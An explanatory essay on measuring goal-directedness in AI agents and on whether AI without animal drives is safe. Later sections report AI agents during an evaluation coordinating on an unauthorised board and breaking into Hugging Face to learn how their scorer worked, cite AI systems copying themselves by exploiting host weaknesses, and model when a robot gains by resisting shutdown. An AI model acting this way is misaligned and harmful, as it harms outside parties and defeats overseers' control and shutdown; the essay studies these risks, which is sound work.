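In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks picked at random reach 15 cm on average. If a model could average 17 cm with the measuring skill it has but averages 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, and its score is 0.75.

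To estimate R*, the researchers tested each skill separately and then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that always used it.

| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating one block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
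| Plan and execute | Actually build those two towers | The same, plus building a tower to order |
| Combined | Build the two towers without knowing the heights | All of these |

In the tasks that involved building the two towers, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each setting.

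Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly because they took too few measurements. A measurement of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging nine measurements would reduce the error to about a third of that. Every model took many fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm for the three tallest, a range about as wide as the typical error. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built the towers without doing so.

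Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully, and chance could explain the remaining gap. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but no better than the others when it also had to plan them, so it scored lower than its skill would suggest. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

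The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task, though every task involved blocks. The models are also old. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept making up the environment's replies, and the strongest models of 2026 are of that kind. We can therefore infer little about current products from these scores, but the method still applies to them.

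A low score has at least two explanations. The model may pursue the assigned goal weakly, or it may also be pursuing something else. Companies train models to be brief and finish promptly, which could easily lead a model to stop measuring too early. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal weighing a goal against the effort of reaching it. They tested only for pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so their score can't show which explanation is right.

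### A useless key in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with publicly available weights, navigate to a goal square on grids written as text. The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference.

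Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs on these grids, compared with 76% on identical grids without a key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having, and that this competed with the instruction in the prompt.

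A second, small network was trained to read the model's internal activity and show what the model had registered about the grid. It identified the contents of about 70% of squares and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. It was much less accurate about walls. Of the model's wrong moves, 58% would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. A model that moves sensibly toward where it takes the goal to be is pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. Some of the 58% must be luck, since there are only four moves and two of them often lead closer to the goal.

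It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the second network found. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in one layer at the places where they had read the map, the model's moves stayed the same. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The decoded map is therefore evidence that the model has information about the goal, but weaker evidence that this information guides its moves.

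### How to run outcome devaluation on an AI agent

Experimenters showed that rats press a lever for the sake of the food by spoiling the food somewhere else and watching whether the rats still pressed. The useless key comes close to this, but it was useless from the start, so the model never had to revise what the key was worth. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests for people, but their own tasks measure effort. The following experiment is an illustration of how one could apply the test to an office agent:

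1. Someone asks the agent to convert 200 customer records to a new format so that the company can send a newsletter, and 200 supplier records so that it can pass an audit. The agent handles one record at a time and decides which kind to do next.
2. After a while, the agent has to look up a meeting in the company calendar. There it finds a notice that the company has cancelled the newsletter for good. In half of the runs, an otherwise identical notice cancels a different newsletter, one that doesn't use these records.
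3. The agent goes back to the records. The conversion tool works exactly as before, and nobody mentions the newsletter.

If the agent converts customer records for the sake of the newsletter, it should now stop, or ask whether anyone still needs them, and continue with the supplier records. In the notation of the rat experiments, a conversion is still as likely to produce a usable record, but the record's value u has dropped to zero. The supplier records correspond to the rat's second food. An agent that abandoned both jobs might only have been reacting to bad news. The other half of the runs tests whether the word "cancelled" alone makes the agent stop.

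An agent could also keep going out of something like habit. After a hundred nearly identical steps, another one is the obvious continuation of the text, and Everitt and colleagues saw weaker models get stuck repeating the same measurement. An experimenter could test for this by placing the notice after 5 records in some runs and after 150 in others. If the agent stopped when the notice came early but carried on when it came late, it would resemble the overtrained rats that kept pressing for food they disliked.

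The test is harder to interpret with AI agents than with rats because the agent is acting on an instruction. An agent that finishes the customer records may have understood that the newsletter is cancelled but concluded that its instruction was to convert 200 records, as a conscientious clerk might. The experimenter would therefore have to state the purpose clearly in the request, and perhaps say that the agent may drop work that no longer serves that purpose.

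A contingency degradation test is easy to add. Instead of a cancellation, the agent finds a calendar notice that another program will convert every customer record overnight. The newsletter still matters, but the records will be ready whether or not the agent works on them, so ΔP, the difference its work makes, falls to zero. An agent that passed both tests would meet the criteria that Heyes and Dickinson set for rats, at least for this task. The same design would work for a robot that is carrying glasses to the dining room when it hears that the family has called off the dinner.

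### Whose goal does a high score reveal?

If the agent passes, it has shown that it converts records because of what the records are for, but the newsletter was still the company's idea. The test doesn't depend on where the goal came from, and neither do the formal measures. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives the same score to a mouse and a robot that choose the cheese equally often, because the formula contains only their choices and the candidate goal.

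Varying the instructions and comparing scores for different goals can show whether a system's goal depends on what it is told. Suppose a robot fetches cheese when someone says "cheese" and bread when someone says "bread", and people ask for each half the time. If it is scored only on whether it ends up with cheese, it gets 0, the same as random choice. If it is scored on whether it ends up with what someone asked for, it gets the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that measuring how goal-directed such a system is requires including the instruction. A mouse that goes for cheese whatever anyone says gets 0.69 on cheese alone.

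But a goal can be independent of instructions and still come from a designer, as with Walter's tortoises. If an engineer wires a robot to fetch cheese and ignore all requests, it will get the same two scores as the mouse.

Training may also give a system a goal that nobody intended. The useless key's effect on the agent is a small example, if Arghal and colleagues are right about its cause. Kenton and colleagues analyse a more serious one, a system that recommends content to people. Suppose its designers don't want it to change people's opinions, so they reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for real clicks. Suppose also that they built this model from records of how past users reacted to recommendations. If recommendations shifted people's opinions in a different way, the predicted clicks would change, and so would what the system learns to recommend. By the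 test in *Discovering Agents*, the system is therefore influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its designers tried to prevent this.

Nobody assigned this goal on purpose, but it isn't clearly the system's own, because the system will run just as well if opinions don't change. Barandiaran and colleagues count a goal as a system's own only if reaching it helps keep the system going. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would have to examine what happens to the system when it fails to reach the goal, and none of these tests measures that.

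## Whether AI without animal drives is safe, 2012 to 2026

An AI system can do well on every test of goal-directedness while pursuing only goals that people gave it. Some writers find this reassuring, since a machine with no goals of its own would seem to have no reason to deceive or fight people. An older, more cautious proposal would have kept AI systems from acting at all.

### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's reply

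Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that a very intelligent system need not maximise anything in the world. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. He was objecting to the view of the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected a future AI system to maximise some quantity, with disastrous results unless that quantity closely matched what people value. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but only scores possible routes and displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can ask for another, and the software has no reason to trick him.

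He called a system of this kind a tool. It works in two steps:

1. It calculates which action would do best by some measure, using the data it already has.
2. It shows people the result, along with the likely effects and the alternatives.

An agent makes the same calculation as a tool and then performs the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could almost always leave out the instruction to act without losing the intelligence. A tool that needed more data could recommend how people should collect them. He expected highly capable AI to work this way by default, because nearly all software did.

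By 2026, companies were selling coding agents, so the default had moved away from tools. The essayist Gwern explains in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that one should expect this shift because agents are better than tools at both getting things done and learning.

The argument about getting things done starts with the time people take. Suppose a trading program needs one second to choose a trade and a person needs another second to approve it. If engineers make the program a hundred times faster, the total falls from 2 seconds to 1.01, so trading less than doubles in speed. If they also remove the person, the total falls to 0.01 seconds. When a person takes up a share h of the total time, improving the machine can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/h. This limit is a case of Amdahl's law from computer science.

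Human involvement may also stop improving the result. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

A system that can choose its data often needs less of it to learn. A medical trial that examines results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Many neural networks also choose which parts of an image or sentence to process most closely. Gwern counts all these choices as actions and gives a short proof that agents need never do worse than tools, since an agent can do whatever a tool does by limiting itself to giving answers.

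The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also concerns performance, not safety, and an agent's additional options include harmful ones. "Agency" in Gwern's argument about learning requires very little. A network can choose to look more closely at one corner of a photograph without having a purpose beyond the one it was trained for.

Gwern's doubts about the safety of tools are more persuasive. A tool's summary might leave out the one drawback people would care about, and the more they trust the tool, the less they will check. Even a route planner that doesn't control any cars can make traffic worse when drivers all follow it.

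### A car can't wait for permission to brake

Gwern writes that people want to arrive without having to drive, rather than to get excellent driving directions. A self-driving car is therefore a good test of whether robots need agency, because asking a passenger to approve each movement would defeat the car's purpose and be dangerous. If a passenger took a second and a half to read a warning and approve braking, a car going 100 km/h would travel about 42 metres in that time, so it would reach a dog 30 metres ahead before it began to brake.

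So the car must be able to act without approval. But the passenger still chooses the destination, and engineers decide how the car weighs speed against safety. The car needs delegated action, meaning permission to choose its own movements to reach somebody else's goal, and it would be a worse taxi if it chose the destination too. The argument about learning leads to the same conclusion, since a car could decide which junctions to study more carefully because its owner wants it to drive better.

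Karnofsky's proposal still works for decisions that can wait. The same car could brake without asking but display three routes and let the passenger pick. A household robot could catch a falling glass at once but ask before throwing away a pile of papers. Human approval is useful when there is time to think and a mistake would be hard to undo. It only helps if people keep reading the requests, though, and someone who has approved two hundred sensible ones may not read the next.

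### Dividing agency among several systems

The taxi example shows that a goal and the ability to pursue it can come from different sources. To get anything done, an agent needs a goal, some knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and a means of acting. One creature may supply all four, or several people and machines may each supply some of them.

| | Goal | Knowledge of the situation | Plan | Means of acting |
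|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a route planner | Driver | Driver and app | Mostly the app | Driver |
| Driverless taxi | Passenger | Car | Car | Car |
| Doctor treating a patient in a coma | Patient, through earlier wishes | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| Mouse in a pantry | Mouse | Mouse | Mouse | Mouse |

People can plan how to achieve a goal without wanting to achieve it, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. A planning system might likewise produce good plans for any goal someone typed in, although engineers may find it hard to build a powerful planner and be sure that training hasn't given it goals of its own.

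Eric Drexler, who writes about the future of technology, has argued that even very advanced AI could consist of many specialised services instead of one system with aims of its own. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry quotes Drexler's description of current AI systems that call up dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity that unites them. A model that runs only long enough to translate a contract has little opportunity to plan anything harmful. This is a reason to build AI systems from such parts, but the degree of protection depends on what the parts can pass to one another.

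### Evolved drives and programmed goals

Harvey (2024) argues in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* that AI researchers have overwhelmingly built tools for people to use, and that these tools have no agency or motivations. On this view, the human users are entirely to blame for the risks, because "the robots could not care less". But indifference alone doesn't make a robot safe, because a robot that doesn't care about ruling the world also won't care about flooding the kitchen, unless someone has made avoiding floods part of its task.

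Boudry gives a fuller version, which distinguishes two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals are drives that it takes into every situation, and they are tied to a sense of self and an urge to survive. A computer has narrow targets that depend on the context, and it has no self that it wants to preserve. A chess program, for example, tries only to win the current game. Boudry expects an AI system to do nothing indefinitely if nobody asks it for anything. He thinks many AI researchers imagine that machines will want power because the researchers are evolved creatures and project their own drives onto machines.

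The argument relies on natural selection to explain where such drives come from. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems would make them selfish. They use the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
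3. Offspring inherit those differences.

Here is an illustration of how much these conditions can do. Suppose that one program in a million tends to escape deletion and so leaves 10% more copies per generation than the others. After n generations, its descendants stand to the ordinary programs in the ratio

10⁻⁶ × 1.1ⁿ

This ratio reaches 1 after about 145 generations, when half of the programs tend to escape deletion. None of them has to want to survive for the survivors to become more common. Over a much longer time, the same process can produce creatures that do want to survive.

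Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so many breeds became gentle. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. In the example, suppose a company finds and discards a share d of the evasive programs in each generation before it copies the rest. The factor 1.1 then becomes 1.1 × (1 − d). If d is 20%, the factor is 0.88 and the evasive programs die out. If d is below about 9%, they still spread.

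Developers control which models they copy and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Drexler says that developers select network settings, designs and training methods, not whole systems that must struggle to survive. This is good evidence that natural selection has not yet given AI systems a mouse's drives, as it gave them to mice.

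Selection by people is weaker evidence that AI systems are safe than that they are unselfish, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that understands the selection process and hides its selfishness to pass. They reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair answer if selfishness has to build up gradually over generations. But a single round of training can leave a system with a goal that nobody intended, as the recommendation system in *Discovering Agents* illustrates. Boudry and Friederich place catastrophes without a gradual build-up of selfishness outside their argument.

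### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that AI development is moving closer to open-ended evolution. They suggest that evolving AI could mark one of the major transitions in the history of life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. The three researchers think that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

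Like Boudry and Friederich, they distinguish selection by people from blind selection. In a breeder scenario, people decide what gets copied, while in an ecosystem scenario, programs copy themselves and compete without human control. This already happens in Tierra, a closed simulation where small programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races have appeared there, though nobody wrote them into the code.

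Their most striking example of a technique close to this is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model modify it, and tests the new version on programming problems. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the problems, so they still decide which agents have descendants. He is right that this is breeding. But the people who choose a test don't choose every trait that helps an agent pass it, and some of those traits may be unwelcome.

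The PNAS paper's best argument against the comparison with farm animals is that breeders and AI companies select for different traits. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control. AI companies select for intelligence, and human control over machines depends partly on humans being more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This comparison doesn't help much, because a chess program can only move chess pieces, whereas a coding agent can change files on the computer it runs on.

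The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and change. Users may keep the versions that hold people's attention, get past filters or attack other computers. Boudry considers this still to be breeding, done by thousands of people with different tastes, much as medieval villagers bred dogs. On this view, the resulting harm comes from human intentions and not from a struggle for survival. That seems right, and it matters for deciding whom to regulate, but it does not reduce the harm to someone whose bank account an AI agent has emptied.

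Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures easy to miss. If a model does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000, there is a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 tasks will reveal no such failure. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily. Boudry points out that dog breeders couldn't see inside their animals either, but a breeder who overlooks a vicious streak has one bad litter, while a company puts copies of the same model to work everywhere at once.

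Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They point out that uncontrolled evolution requires systems that can copy themselves, as these can, though they don't claim that evolution produced this behaviour. The experiments don't show such copies surviving outside a laboratory for many generations with inherited differences, but they make it harder to treat uncontrolled evolution as a remote possibility.

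Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, but thinks some will probably escape human control one day anyway. He is optimistic about what would follow. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems help to hunt down the others, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction. There, one species was much more intelligent than the others, which is the situation people worry about with AI. He replies that escaped systems would also have to compete with obedient ones, so his optimism depends on the obedient ones staying obedient and as capable as the escaped ones.

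Both sides accept the difference between breeding and blind selection, so they mainly disagree about how close AI systems are to moving from the first to the second. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure this by examining the whole system in which a model runs, since a harmless model could become evolvable once someone gives it the means to make, change and distribute copies.

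### Hossaini's worry about machines like bacteria

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Boudry that today's AI systems pursue only assigned goals and that intelligence doesn't supply motives, but his conclusion is less reassuring. He argues that if danger comes from the kind of agency living things have, a machine could be dangerous without being intelligent, and he notes that bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do.

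Hossaini uses "agency" to mean roughly the self-maintaining kind, plus the ability to reproduce. Bacteria have it, but a virus does nothing outside a cell. Computer programs are more like viruses, because they need machines that somebody else builds and powers. Hossaini fears machines that could gather their own energy and make their own replacements. Such machines might spread like zebra mussels, which invade lakes and rivers without planning to.

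He proposes engineering standards that would keep machines from drawing energy directly from their surroundings. He also wants energy audits of digital networks to detect unexplained activity, and containment plans modelled on those for epidemics. The ban on gathering energy seems badly aimed, and rules about reproduction would come closer to what he fears. The ban would cover a solar-powered lawnmower and the EcoBot robots that run on bacteria, none of which can reproduce, but not software that copied itself onto other people's computers and used their electricity.

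Hossaini's argument applies most directly to engineers who want to give robots survival needs. A robot that must find energy resembles a bacterium in one way, but it is far from being an invasive species as long as people make its parts. If engineers also enabled it to build others like itself, blind selection could begin, and Boudry's main reason for reassurance would no longer apply.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

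Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and began containing them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

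These agents were not hungry and had not been shaped by a long struggle for survival, yet while working on an evaluation that people had set up, they harmed a company that had no part in it. The incident refutes the view that AI systems without animal drives will do no harm. A commenter on Boudry's essay described the attack as effectively self-preservation and replication, but METR's account of the motive doesn't require either.

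It is less clear that the assigned goal alone was enough. Nobody had asked the agents to study the scorer. They may have been trying to do well at the assigned task and studied the scorer as a means to that. Or training that rewarded high scores may have given them an unintended goal of scoring well for its own sake. METR's finding fits both explanations. An experimenter could try to distinguish them by giving agents a scorer that obviously rewards the wrong thing. An agent aiming to do the task well should then do it and report the fault, while one aiming for a high score should do whatever the scorer rewards.

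Neither explanation requires the agents to have had a goal of their own in the self-maintaining sense, so much of what Boudry says about evolution still stands. METR's account doesn't involve many generations of agents competing to survive. People had built the models and started the evaluation, and could still decide which models to train next. In Boudry's terms the agents were domesticated, but he and Friederich had warned against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

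Boudry's description of programmed goals as narrow and short-sighted holds up less well. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company over three days, which had more than narrow effects and is hard to dismiss as a brief lapse. His remark that AI systems do nothing until someone asks isn't reassuring here either, because someone had given these agents a task. Drexler's model of AI as many separate services also seems to offer less protection, because supposedly isolated agents needed only a shared message board to work together. Harvey could fairly blame the people who ran the evaluation, but that wouldn't help them predict what their agents will do next time.

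About 500 of the agents in the same evaluation did not join the attack. Finding out how they differed from those that did could be more useful for safety than deciding whether any of the agents "wanted" anything.

### Staying switched on as a means to an end

Machines might also come to protect themselves without natural selection or built-in needs. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more money, information and computing power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would therefore have a strong drive towards self-preservation unless someone designed them otherwise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for this, which Boudry quotes, is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's argument, and the idea is known as instrumental convergence because very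 different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave this argument aside, so their case about domestication doesn't answer it. Even a perfectly domesticated robot, whose only goal is the one its owner gave it, could have a reason to keep its owner away from the off switch.

How strong the reason is depends on the goal. Let V be what the robot would lose, by the measure it is pursuing, if someone switched it off. Let p be the chance that someone will do so before it finishes, s the chance that resisting would work, and c the cost of resisting. The robot gains by resisting if

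p × s × V > c

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that resisting works half the time.

| Assigned goal | Loss if switched off (V) | Chance of being switched off (p) | Expected gain from resisting, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one question | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| Clean the kitchen tonight | 1 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Keep the house in order indefinitely | 100 | 50% | 25 |
| The same, but a shutdown counts as full success | 0 | 50% | 0 |

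For the third goal, the first day of order is worth 1 and each later day is worth 1% less than the one before, which adds up to 100. If resisting subtracts 0.1, because it takes time and people may notice, only the robot with this goal has a reason to resist.

The main objection to instrumental convergence is that a system may not do what would be useful for its goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power helps with many goals from the claim that very intelligent agents would pursue it. An agent might have a goal for which resources hardly matter, expect resistance to do its goal more harm than good, or never consider such a plan. Engineers also don't pick goals at random, and they can train a system to accept being switched off, as in the table's last row. Boudry calls the whole argument weak and speculative.

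The objection shows that self-preservation isn't inevitable, but the design in the last row is harder to build than it looks. If a shutdown counts as full success, a robot that finds cleaning difficult might break a plate so that someone switches it off. The designer would have to make shutdown exactly as good for the robot as carrying on, and keep the two equal as the robot learns.

The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for part of the theory. Knowing how a scorer works helps with almost any scored task, and many agents apparently sought that knowledge without being told to. METR's finding about their motive is not evidence that they were trying to keep themselves running, which is the part of the theory that bears on the off switch.

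Self-preservation of this kind also differs from an animal's because it can end. A robot whose only task is to bring coffee has no reason to stay switched on once it has done so, while a mouse that has eaten still runs from the cat. Short tasks with a clear end are therefore safer to assign than a task like keeping the house in order, which the robot never finishes.
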